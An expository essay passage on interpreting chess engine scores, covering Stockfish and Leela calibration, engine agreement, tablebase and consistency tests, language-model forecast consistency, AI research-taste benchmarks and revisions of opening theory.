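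If Stockfish had given the Caro-Kann +0.30 just before this change, it would have given about +0.38 just after it. The refit changed only the displayed scores and probabilities, and the engine would choose the same moves as before, so the higher score would not mean that it had found something new for White.

With the new constants and all 78 points of material on the board, as in the Caro-Kann, a score of +0.30 means about a 6% chance of a White win, a 94% chance of a draw and less than a 1% chance of a Black win. The player's view that Black is fine may therefore be much closer to the engine's evaluation than it looks from the score.

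### Whose games the percentages describe

These probabilities are calibrated to games between near-identical copies of Stockfish. With perfect play, the result of every position is already fixed as a win, a draw or a loss. If Stockfish wins half its games from positions at +1.00, the fitted curve is the same whether half of those positions are theoretically won or all of them are drawn and the defending copy goes wrong half the time.

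Kaufman considers a win with perfect play more likely than not when the score is above +1.00, and he is confident of a win above +2.00. This rule is sensible because top engines rarely make serious mistakes, but it adds an assumption that the game results don't test. According to Stockfish's documentation, the share of draws at 0.00 is expected to approach 100% as engines improve, so the curve will change even though the positions' true results won't.

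The curve also depends on the choice of games. Top engines almost always draw from balanced openings, so the developers fit the curve to games from openings that give one side an edge. The curve is then applied to all sorts of positions, including quiet ones unlike those in the sample.

Stockfish's WDL probabilities also aren't independent evidence about a position, because the engine computes all three from the score and the material. In the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* (2020), a user asked why an early version gave White winning chances with only the two kings on the board, which is a certain draw. Another user replied that Stockfish had won and lost many games after reaching a score of 0.00 late in the game. The probability described all those games together, even though this particular position could only be drawn. The September 2026 formula still gives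 each lone king about a 4 in 1,000 chance of winning.

Fortresses, where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break, can cause more practical errors. If the engine scores a fortress at +3.00, the formula converts that score into a near-certain win, although the position is a draw. Stockfish 18's developers reported that it evaluates fortresses much better, which suggests that earlier versions had trouble with them.

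Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss directly, so it can distinguish a dead draw from a sharp position in which either side might win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* describes a game against Stockfish in which Stockfish's score was 0.00 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's estimate of the chance of a draw was below 50% until move 50. The game was drawn, which is compatible with both evaluations.

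But Leela's probabilities also depend on the games used to train it. At default settings, its strong networks of 2023 gave a draw from the starting position a probability of about 58%, while the Stockfish output quoted earlier, from a search to depth 5, gives about 86%. Leela's developers had already spent years trying to make its probabilities more realistic, partly by correcting for blunders they had deliberately introduced into the training games. The two engines' other probabilities can still differ even though +1.00 now means the same thing in both.

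### The same score in human games

People convert advantages less reliably than engines do. Lichess has fitted its own curve to games between players rated 2300 on its site:

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

Despite the name, this is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, so a level position gets 50%. At +1.00 the Lichess curve gives 59%. Stockfish's 50% at +1.00 counts only wins, so the higher Lichess figure doesn't mean that people do better than engines from such positions. Adding half a point for each draw brings Stockfish's expected score to 75%, which the Lichess curve doesn't reach until the advantage is almost +3.00.

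Grandmasters fall between the two. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, analysed about 4,500 recent games and fitted a curve of the same shape with a constant of 0.007545. The expected scores compare as follows, using Stockfish's September 2026 curve with 58 points of material:

| Engine score | Stockfish against itself | Grandmasters | Lichess players rated 2300 |
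|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 51% | 56% | 53% |
| +1.00 | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +2.00 | Almost 100% | 82% | 68% |

The human curves are much flatter overall, but not near zero. Stockfish nearly always holds the draw from a slightly worse position, so a small edge is worth little against it. People defending the same position make mistakes that turn some small edges into wins. So +0.30 in the Caro-Kann may help a grandmaster more than it helps an engine.

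The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the human curves are based on scores from earlier versions of Stockfish, which used a different scale. If Lichess kept its formula after the September refit, the Win% of a position whose score went from +0.78 to +1.00 would rise from 57% to 59%, even if people played it the same way as before. jk_182 also found that the grandmaster curve overestimates results from about +3.00 upwards.

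For human games, Kaufman treats a score between 0 and 1 as the chance that the position will become winning before it becomes level. At +0.50, the two outcomes should be equally likely, given the mistakes people make. He admits this rule might not be technically correct. A score also doesn't show how hard the moves are to find, and +10 may depend on five brilliant moves in a row.

One of his examples shows how human results can differ from the engine score. In a main line of the Smith-Morra Gambit, where White gives up a pawn for space, modern engines rate Black's position as slightly better, but White scored 57% in his database. That fits his view that cramped positions are harder to play, but he had only 59 games, so the result could easily be due to chance.

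Leela has settings that adjust its probabilities to the players' ratings. In *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, setting both players to 2800, the level of the world's best, lowered the predicted share of draws but left the general shape of the game's graph unchanged. The search still runs at full strength, so it finds tactics that the players would miss. These adjustments help predict results between people, but they provide no new evidence about whether Black can force a draw.

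### When different scores don't conflict

Kaufman's clearest example is a rook ending in which White has four pawns and Black has three, all on the same side of the board. Chess theorists regard it as a draw. On his laptop, without tablebases, Stockfish gave +0.04 almost at once and 0.00 after a couple of minutes. Leela gave +0.19 at first and +0.18 after a few minutes.

In his view, Stockfish's score predicts the result between nearly perfect players, while Leela's reflects what would happen at grandmaster level. The engines' search methods account for much of the difference. In Stockfish's search, one adequate defence is enough to bring the score down to 0.00. Leela averages over many lines, including some in which Black defends badly, and those lines keep the average above zero. "Grandmaster level" is a loose description, since nobody fitted Leela's default scores to grandmasters' games.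 Still, a player can accept both scores and conclude that Black should draw but has to be careful.

Other differences come from how people run the engine. In 2021 David Anton Guijarro, playing Black against Magnus Carlsen, could capture White's queen on move 41 or move his own queen to g7. Kaufman compared several versions of Stockfish on the two moves:

| Version and setup | Queen to g7 | Capturing the queen |
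|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 on the site 365chess | +0.37 (depth 42) | +0.72 (depth 42) |
| Stockfish 16 on Lichess | +0.4 (depth 42) | +2.3 (depth 42) |
| Smaller "lite" version on Lichess | +0.3 (depth 45) | +2.9 (depth 45) |
| Latest version on 16 threads, with tablebases | +0.35 (depth 40) | +4.64 (depth 40) |

All four setups score the move to g7 as defensible, but only the first gives a score at which capturing the queen might be defensible too. Anton Guijarro captured it and lost. Kaufman believes, after some testing, that 365chess had switched off the neural network without telling its users.

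The last and strongest setup gave the clearest verdict at the lowest depth, so a user who trusted the deepest search would have chosen badly. That setup also had a newer version, more computing power and tablebases, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

A 2023 game between Leinier Dominguez and Pranav Anand better isolates the effect of search time. Black had to choose between two neighbouring squares for his king. Torch, the engine on Chess.com, rated the two moves about equal until it reached depth 34. From then on, it showed a significant advantage for Black after one move, while the other let White stay in the game. Kaufman suspects that two commentators missed the difference because they didn't let their engines run long enough. He estimates that a phone needs about 100 times as long as a very powerful computer to do the same analysis.

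The same engine can give different results for the same position. When a search runs on several processor cores, its timing varies, so repeating it often produces a different move or score. Setting Stockfish to show several alternative moves also weakens its analysis of the best one, because it divides its search among them.

### When engines really disagree

Engines disagree about the result only if their scores measure the same thing and still differ after long searches. The gap between two scores is a poor guide to how much the engines disagree. Scores of +3.00 and +5.00 both mean an almost certain win, while +0.90 and +1.10 correspond to winning chances of 38% and 62% on Stockfish's September 2026 curve.

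To test whether two engines really disagree, the player can run current versions of both for a long time, then enter each engine's preferred line into the other. If one engine's score changes sharply after a few moves, that engine had probably missed something. In the Carlsen game, for example, a player could enter the capture and follow the line until the weaker setup's score rose. If neither score changes much, the player still can't prove either estimate right.

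The stronger engine then deserves more weight, but perhaps not much more. Chessdom's *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal* records that Stockfish beat Leela in the final of the 2025 Top Chess Engine Championship with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses. Leela's 21 wins don't mean that it was right in a fifth of their disagreements, because events like this often start from openings that favour one side, and the loser may have begun some games in a lost position. The match score also doesn't show which engine is more reliable on the kind of position in dispute.

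### What agreement is worth

Engines agree more often than they disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two engines judge whether positions are wins or draws, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68).

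Now suppose both engines are wrong in 12% of cases. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, so each errs alone in 8%, and both are right in 72%. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.72/0.84, or about 86%. The second engine's agreement therefore raises the player's confidence from 80% to 86%, less than half the gain that independent errors would have given. If the engines always made the same mistakes, their agreement would add nothing.

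In general, if each engine has an error rate of e and both are wrong in a fraction c of all cases,

P(right | they agree) = (1 − 2e + c) / (1 − 2e + 2c).

Without an answer key, a user can't tell from frequent agreement whether engines are very accurate or share the same mistakes. The engines in the second example agree 84% of the time. Two engines with independent errors would also agree that often if each were right about 91% of the time, and their shared answers would then be right 99% of the time.

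Adding more engines has the same problem. If a flaw in shared training data makes every engine wrong on the same 10% of positions, a majority vote can't be right on more than 90% of positions, however many engines are included.

There is good evidence that leading engines share a great deal of training data. The release notes for Stockfish 17 call Leela's data "essential" for training its networks. Stockfish 18 trained on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and version 19 extended the practice. If Leela's network overrates a type of position, Stockfish's network has probably learned some of that error. Stockfish's search may still correct the error in positions where a concrete line exposes it. The search is less likely to help in a slow opening position, where the error shows only after dozens of moves.

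Engines share designs as well as data. According to release notes in the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), PlentyChess introduced a way to give its network information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish, Reckless and other top engines have since adopted it. A shared design is weaker evidence of shared errors than shared data is, since two networks with the same design can learn different things from different games.

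Some engines are closer to copies. In the same forum thread, a programmer asked for a place on a rating list for an engine that shipped with Stockfish's networks, and the tester asked him to replace them with his own first. The announcement of Stockfish 15.1 reports a legal settlement establishing that two commercial engines, Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, were derived from Stockfish. A customer who checked Stockfish's evaluation with Houdini 6 was therefore partly checking it against the same program. ChessDB, an online database of more than 45 billion positions, is not an independent check either, because its evaluations come from computers running Stockfish.

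None of this measures how often Stockfish and Leela are wrong together, which the calculation requires. The engines aren't interchangeable, since 57 of the 100 games in their 2025 final had a winner. But if both prefer White in the Caro-Kann, a player should be only a little more confident than after consulting one. Checking a line by hand, or following it to a tablebase position, would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the same training data.

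## Testing evaluations against exact answers and for consistency

The true value of a chess opening such as the Caro-Kann is unknown, but tablebases give the exact result, with perfect play, of positions with few pieces. Researchers can run an engine on these positions without tablebase access and count how often its chosen move worsens the result. A low error rate would be some reason to trust the engine in other positions, though how much depends on how similar they are to the ones tested.

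### Engine moves checked against tablebases

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to study people's mistakes in chess. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result with best play, for example by turning a win into a draw. An engine's scores can't define blunders this way, because an engine may score two moves differently when both lead to the same result. In positions with at most six pieces, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. A player's average error rate can therefore hide large differences between kinds of position, and the same may be true of engines.

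*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) applied almost the same standard to Leela. The study tested version 0.27 of the engine, with a network from 2021, on every legal position from nine endgames with three or four pieces, except those where the side to move was already lost or every move led to the same result. In each of the remaining 20.7 million or so positions, Leela first chose the move to which its network gave the highest probability, without any search, and then chose again with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 positions.

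In a thesis with the same title, Haque (2021) added a random sample of about 830,000 positions from one five-piece endgame, in which a king, queen and rook face a king and queen. The table shows how often Leela's move gave away a win or a draw:

| Pieces on the board | Network alone | 400 positions searched | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0092% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.2306% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
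| Five (one endgame) | 1.8573% | 0.0857% | 0.0516% | 0.0278% |

In four-piece positions, searching 400 positions cut the number of mistakes from 47,581 to 714, and searching 1,600 cut it to 89. Training made a large difference too. An early network, saved after 60 training updates, made mistakes in about 10% of the four-piece positions when it played without search.

The mistakes clustered in certain positions. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. Without search, the network chose a losing move in 2% of those draws but gave up the win in only 0.15% of won positions. When Haque and colleagues sorted positions by distance from checkmate, the network did worst at distances that few positions have, even when checkmate was close. It may have seen few such positions in training, though the researchers didn't count them. Search corrected the mistakes close to checkmate, leaving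 only those in positions where the win or loss was many moves away.

More search can also temporarily make the chosen move worse. In one position, each side has a king and a pawn, and White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. The network alone chose that move. With a search of up to 1,600 positions, Leela moved the king instead, which only draws, because the network gave higher values to the positions after the king move. At about 2,200 positions, the search reached a line in which both pawns become queens and White then captures Black's queen. From 2,700 positions onwards, Leela chose the pawn move. Averaging didn't cancel the network's errors here because they were in the same direction until the search went beyond the positions the network had misjudged.

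We can't apply these error rates to the Caro-Kann. They rise steeply from four pieces to five, but the five-piece figure comes from a single difficult endgame, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to the extra piece or extend the trend to thirty-two pieces. The tests also count every legal position equally, including many that would never arise in a real game. Finally, they grade moves, whereas the Caro-Kann player disputes a score, and a tablebase can show that a position is a draw but doesn't contain scores like +0.30.

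Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with a later version of Leela. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32% and 1.07%. The researchers then let both engines search 400 positions in some of the endgames where their results had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

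But this comparison favours Leela. Stockfish evaluates each position quickly but more roughly, and relies on searching many more positions. Fluri and colleagues found that Stockfish 15.1 had to search about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Leela did with 400. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below Stockfish's full strength.

All these results are for engines from 2021 to 2023. Stockfish's developers have since trained new networks on far more data, so its error rates today are probably lower. Players can also connect either engine to tablebases, so it doesn't have to rely on its own judgment in such simple endgames.

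### Puzzles and blind spots

An average over millions of positions can hide a rare failure that decides a game. Plaskett's puzzle is a well-known test for such failures. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and in 1987 the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In a corrected version, White can force checkmate in fifteen moves but has to sacrifice a knight.

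Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave this version to both engines. Stockfish 14 found the checkmate after about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela had not found it after searching 60 million positions. It rated Black as clearly better and ranked the correct first move fourth. Its network had given that move a low probability, so only 7.4% of the search went into it, while 92.5% went into a different move. Once the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

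Stockfish had also been wrong at first. On the original version of the puzzle, it gave Black an advantage of 2.84 after about a minute, and the right move wasn't among its top five. After 18 minutes it gave White an advantage of 3.99.

Entering a suspected move by hand can change the engine's evaluation because the engine may have searched that move very little. The puzzle illustrates this, but one puzzle isn't enough to tell which engine is more reliable, and both versions are now old.

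Some blind spots may come from what is hard for networks to learn. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied Nim, a game in which players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If every heap has just one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd and loses when it is even. Someone who can't see whether there is one more heap can't tell who is winning, even if they can see all the others. A partial view is usually more informative in chess, because a side that is better on most of the board is probably better overall.

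Neural networks have trouble learning rules from examples when the rules depend on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. A program that Zhou and Riis built on AlphaZero's design could master Nim only with fewer than ten heaps, although a short parity calculation solves the game for any number of heaps.

Parity also matters in some chess endgames, where a player who runs out of safe waiting moves loses. The researchers constructed one in which White wins only by advancing a certain pawn one square. Leela's network gave that move a probability of 20.7% and a losing move by another pawn 50.4%. The engine switched to the right move after searching only a few positions. But in a position from a game against Stockfish 12, it failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves after searching more than a million positions.

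Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. A champion can win by steering the game towards positions it handles well, so playing strength is weaker evidence of how well an engine evaluates positions it would normally avoid. An engine would not normally avoid the first moves of the Caro-Kann, but it might avoid some of the sharp lines that people prepare at home.

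Superhuman programs for the board game Go have lost to strategies that researchers designed to exploit their weaknesses. Zhou and Riis also cite work by Lan and colleagues in which small changes to a position could lead KataGo, a leading Go program, to choose a worse move, even when the best move stayed the same. So a program's record against ordinary opponents doesn't show how it will do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

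### Checking whether answers fit together

Tablebases don't help with openings, and most subjects outside chess have nothing like them. Fluri and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require known answers. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

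In general, the tester looks for inputs related in some way, P, which guarantees that the true answers are related in another way, Q. The model is consistent if its own answers always have the second relation too:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Here f(x) is the model's answer to input x. In the football example, P is the fact that the first event requires the second, and Q is the rule that the first probability can't be higher than the second. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

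The rules of chess supply several such relations. The researchers tested Leela on four of them, with a search of 400 positions for each evaluation. Evaluations ran from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The last three columns show how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than the given amount:

| Change that shouldn't affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
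|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

The 400,000 positions came from the middle part of master games. For the last check, the researchers generated random positions without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board would change the game. Such positions are rare in real games, which may be one reason Leela failed this check most often.

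A difference of 0.05 matters little, and the evaluation can reasonably change slightly after a recommended move because less of the game remains uncertain. But a difference above 0.5 is more than half the distance between a draw and a win. The recommended-move check found the rook move after which Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0%.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. When the researchers raised the search limit from 400 positions to 3,200, failures of the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. At that rate, halving the failures takes roughly two to four times as much search.

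Random sampling also understates how many serious failures a determined tester can find. For the check that rotates the board, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the positions that produced the largest differences. With 1,600 positions per evaluation, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.01% for random sampling.

They also ran the checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its network and once with its old hand-written evaluation function. They adjusted the amount of search until each version was as strong as Leela. When they swapped the two sides' positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases with the network but only 1.4% with the hand-written function. The hand-written version had searched about fifty times as many positions, and with equal search it was no more consistent than the network version.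 So equally strong engines can differ in how consistent their evaluations are. The Stockfish percentages aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish converts its scores to probabilities differently.

Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose 10% of an engine's evaluations are badly wrong, and a check catches a fifth of those without ever flagging a good one. If an evaluation passes, the probability that it is badly wrong falls only from 10% to about 8% (0.08/0.98).

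Many errors pass a consistency check because they are consistent with one another. Swapping the two sides would expose an engine that scored every position 0.2 too high for White, because the error would then favour the side it had previously hurt and the two evaluations wouldn't match. But the swap wouldn't expose an engine that overvalued having more space on the board, because White's extra space would become Black's and the engine would overvalue it by the same amount. If White's +0.30 in the Caro-Kann comes from overvaluing space, this check won't reveal it.

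### Forecasts and legal decisions

Consistency checks also work for forecasts, long before anyone knows the outcomes. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried four of them on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were then leading language models. The checks were as follows:

- An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 100%.
- Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer.
- Predictions of a quantity that can only move one way, such as the world record for the 100 metres, should move that way from year to year.
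- Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

The researchers counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations in 11% of the tests with opposites, 13% of those with reworded questions, 16% of those with trends and 59% of those with Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four.

They then told GPT-4 to write the opposite question first and then answer both together. Strong violations fell to 3% on opposite questions but rose from 13% to 17% on reworded ones. Making a model pass one check therefore doesn't make it consistent in general.

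The legal tests show that such checks can work even when people dispute the right answer. People disagree about who should get bail, but few would say a worse criminal record should help a suspect. The researchers took the records of 1,560 suspects and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail using both the original records and altered versions. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

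Another model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. When researchers reworded the fact the model had weighted most heavily, without changing its meaning, half of the predictions of no violation flipped. The model was much more consistent when they reworded a fact chosen at random.

### Consistency in newer models

Those language models are long out of date, but newer ones still give inconsistent answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns. They then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning by betting at the odds those probabilities imply. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities are inconsistent.

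In one example, a model gave a 40.00% probability that a return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor can buy a bet on each range, sell a bet on the combination, and keep the 3.34 percentage point difference whatever the return. With a third of a unit on each of the three bets, the certain profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

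The average certain profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so consistency can help someone choose between models before the outcomes are known. But the models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency. Adding irrelevant details to a question could make the answers ten times as inconsistent.

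Andrews and Sarkar warn against treating consistency as accuracy, because someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) similarly found that larger models looked more consistent, but at least part of the improvement occurred because they became "more confidently degenerate".

Training can make a model more consistent on some checks and less consistent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a small language model to forecast events. After training, inconsistencies in its forecasts, measured by the profit a bettor could make from them, fell by 15% overall and by 75% on questions about whether two events would both happen. They rose by 46% on questions about an event and its opposite.

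In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing contradictions improves forecasts. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, on questions whose outcomes later became known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

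| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations for nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without special training | 4.0% worse | All removed |
| Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities | 2.8% better | All removed |
| Model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts | 9.3% better | 82.5% removed |

Two events are nested when one can't happen without the other, as winning an election by at least five points can't happen without winning it by at least one. The first method in the table made the forecasts perfectly consistent on the rules tested but less accurate. The third method left some contradictions but was the most accurate. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from it, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but correcting it well takes information about which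 forecast to change.

### Judgments that results settle later

Some judgments that nobody can check when they are made can be checked within days. A scientist choosing the next experiment doesn't know whether it will work, but the result soon shows whether the choice was useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used such results to compare AI models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model.

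In each task, the model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Every attempt used the same agent, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The final score came from test data the model hadn't seen.

The researchers recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same agent and limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks.

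For someone deciding whether to follow Opus 5.5's choice of experiments, this is better evidence than a consistency check, because the choices were judged against actual results. But the researchers chose tasks for their quick, clear feedback. In a separate test on four tasks, they stopped telling models how their work would be scored and withheld the scores during the task. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54.

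That drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had also been able to see the scores as they worked, so the lower figure probably understates how the model compares with people under equal conditions. Still, the drop suggests that a model's record on problems with clear feedback may overstate how well it does without such feedback.

A good overall record can also hide a particular weakness. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold. A user could reasonably let such a model choose the experiments but check its claims about what the results showed.

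Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each score will be the same as the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. The newest models' error was about halfway between the simple rule's and a perfect forecaster's. So the models that were good at choosing experiments still couldn't predict the results very precisely.

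Results take much longer to show whether a research problem was worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore compared models' judgments with experts' opinions. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their ratings. The test used 92 pairs of these proposals in which one had a clearly higher rating. Fable 5 picked the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work human researchers in the same fields had chosen to do, and found that the agents fell well short of the human level.

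Both tests measure agreement with people, so they can't show that a model has better judgment than the people who set the standard. If a model gives a low rating to a popular idea that later fails, the rating still lowers the model's score. A test that graded Leela by its agreement with grandmasters would have the same flaw, since it would count a move as a mistake whenever Leela was right and the grandmasters were wrong.

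## How engines changed chess opening theory

Opening theory is a large collection of recommended opening moves, with verdicts on the positions they lead to, that chess players have built up over centuries. Nearly all of these verdicts are speculative, and players have reversed many of them since neural-network engines appeared. In each case, either the old verdict or the new one is wrong, but there is no known correct answer to check them against.

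### The h-pawn and the Grünfeld

In the Grünfeld Defence (1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.Nc3 d5), Black lets White build a large pawn centre and then attacks it, helped by a bishop on g7. White can respond by advancing the h-pawn, on the edge of the board, to h6, where it takes away squares near Black's king. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess* (2022), Doknjas, a Canadian player and opening author, calls this advance perhaps the most popular idea to come from neural-network engines. He says the idea is old, but newer engines rate it much more highly than older ones did. Its use against the Grünfeld rose sharply from 2019, when top players were widely using the new engines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues mention in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that people who studied AlphaZero's games had already noticed that it tended to push the pawns on both edges of the board.

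A pawn on h6 may not matter until many moves later, when it helps to threaten checkmate. If an engine's search stopped before then, only its evaluation function could account for the danger, and Doknjas thinks the older engines were poor at evaluating such long-term factors.

The advance became popular because strong players accepted the new evaluation, but its popularity isn't evidence that White gets better results. Kaufman puts White's advantage in the Grünfeld only slightly above +0.20 and still counts the opening among Black's satisfactory defences. So the engines gave White a promising plan but did not refute the Grünfeld.

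### Grischuk against Nakamura

In 2019 Alexander Grischuk and Hikaru Nakamura, two of the world's best players, met in Moscow in a sharp line of the Catalan opening: 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 d5 4.g3 Be7 5.Bg2 O-O 6.O-O dxc4 7.Qc2 b5 8.a4 b4 9.Nfd2 c6. Black soon wins a pawn, and White gets active pieces in return. According to Doknjas in *The AI Revolution in Chess*, the older engines, which overvalued the extra pawn, favoured 9...c6. Nakamura had already played the line several times and come out of the opening well. Grischuk found that the older engines gave "conflicting evidence" about the resulting positions, but he was sure White's activity would cause Black serious problems. The newer engines' evaluations support his view, and Doknjas calls 9...c6 "highly dubious".

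Grischuk won, but the game is weak confirmation. By Doknjas's own analysis, Grischuk's 25th move was inaccurate, and Nakamura could have replied 25...c5 with only a slightly worse position, but he moved his king into the corner instead. His loss was therefore partly due to a mistake sixteen moves after the disputed one. Doknjas also cites two games from 2019 in which Leela, as White, got an overwhelming position against Stockfish, which had no neural network at the time.

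Black had another ninth move, 9...Nd5, which offers a pawn instead of taking one. Magnus Carlsen prepared it for his 2018 world championship match and didn't get to use it there, but he beat Ding Liren with it a year later. Doknjas thinks it arguably revives the whole line in practice, though he also gives a difficult reply for White, found by Boris Gelfand, which again involves pushing the h-pawn. Carlsen's win doesn't settle whether the move revives the line either, since Ding could still have reached an equal endgame at move 28.

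The engines' low evaluation of 9...c6 therefore applied only to that move and did not justify giving up the whole line. An opening's evaluation depends on the best moves anyone has found so far, so a new move can reverse it even if the engines evaluated every position in the old line correctly.

### How much of a revision is a change of scale

Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand both defended the Elista Endgame as Black in world championship matches. It comes from a line of the Slav Defence (1.d4 d5 2.c4 c6) in which the players exchange queens by move 11. Hiarcs 13.1, an engine Anand used to prepare for his 2010 match, gave White about +0.35, which seemed manageable. Leela now gives White about +0.55, and Kaufman reports that current engines rate the position as borderline lost for Black.

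But the two scores are on different scales. The older engines measured an advantage in pawns, whereas +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. Kaufman estimates that among the world's best players, an advantage of about 0.7 pawns gives that 50% chance. Dividing an old score by 0.7 gives a rough equivalent on the new scale, so +0.35 becomes +0.50. By this estimate, the change of scale accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent rise in the Elista Endgame.

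The same conversion makes other revisions look larger or smaller. Most of the old scores in the table come from Rybka 3, an engine from about 2008 that Anand also used. For the Elista Endgame and the Berlin Defence, Kaufman instead used two engines from around 2000.

| Line | Old score | Old score divided by 0.7 | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elista Endgame | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| Benko Gambit | +0.50 | +0.71 | +0.80 |
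| Pirc Defence | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.52 |
| King's Indian, main line | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.60 |
| Sicilian Dragon | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.51 |
| Modern Benoni | −0.11 | −0.16 | +0.85 |
| Berlin Defence | +0.35 to +0.40 | +0.50 to +0.57 | +0.10 to +0.15 |

The conversion is crude because old engines didn't all value a pawn the same way, but no plausible change of scale would turn a slight edge for Black in the Benoni into a large one for White. Evaluations of the Berlin moved in the opposite direction, and by more than the raw scores suggest.

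For games between people, Kaufman calls an opening dubious for Black if White's score is above +0.50, and losing if it is above +1.00. By that standard, the Elista Endgame is dubious, and calling it "borderline lost" is too strong.

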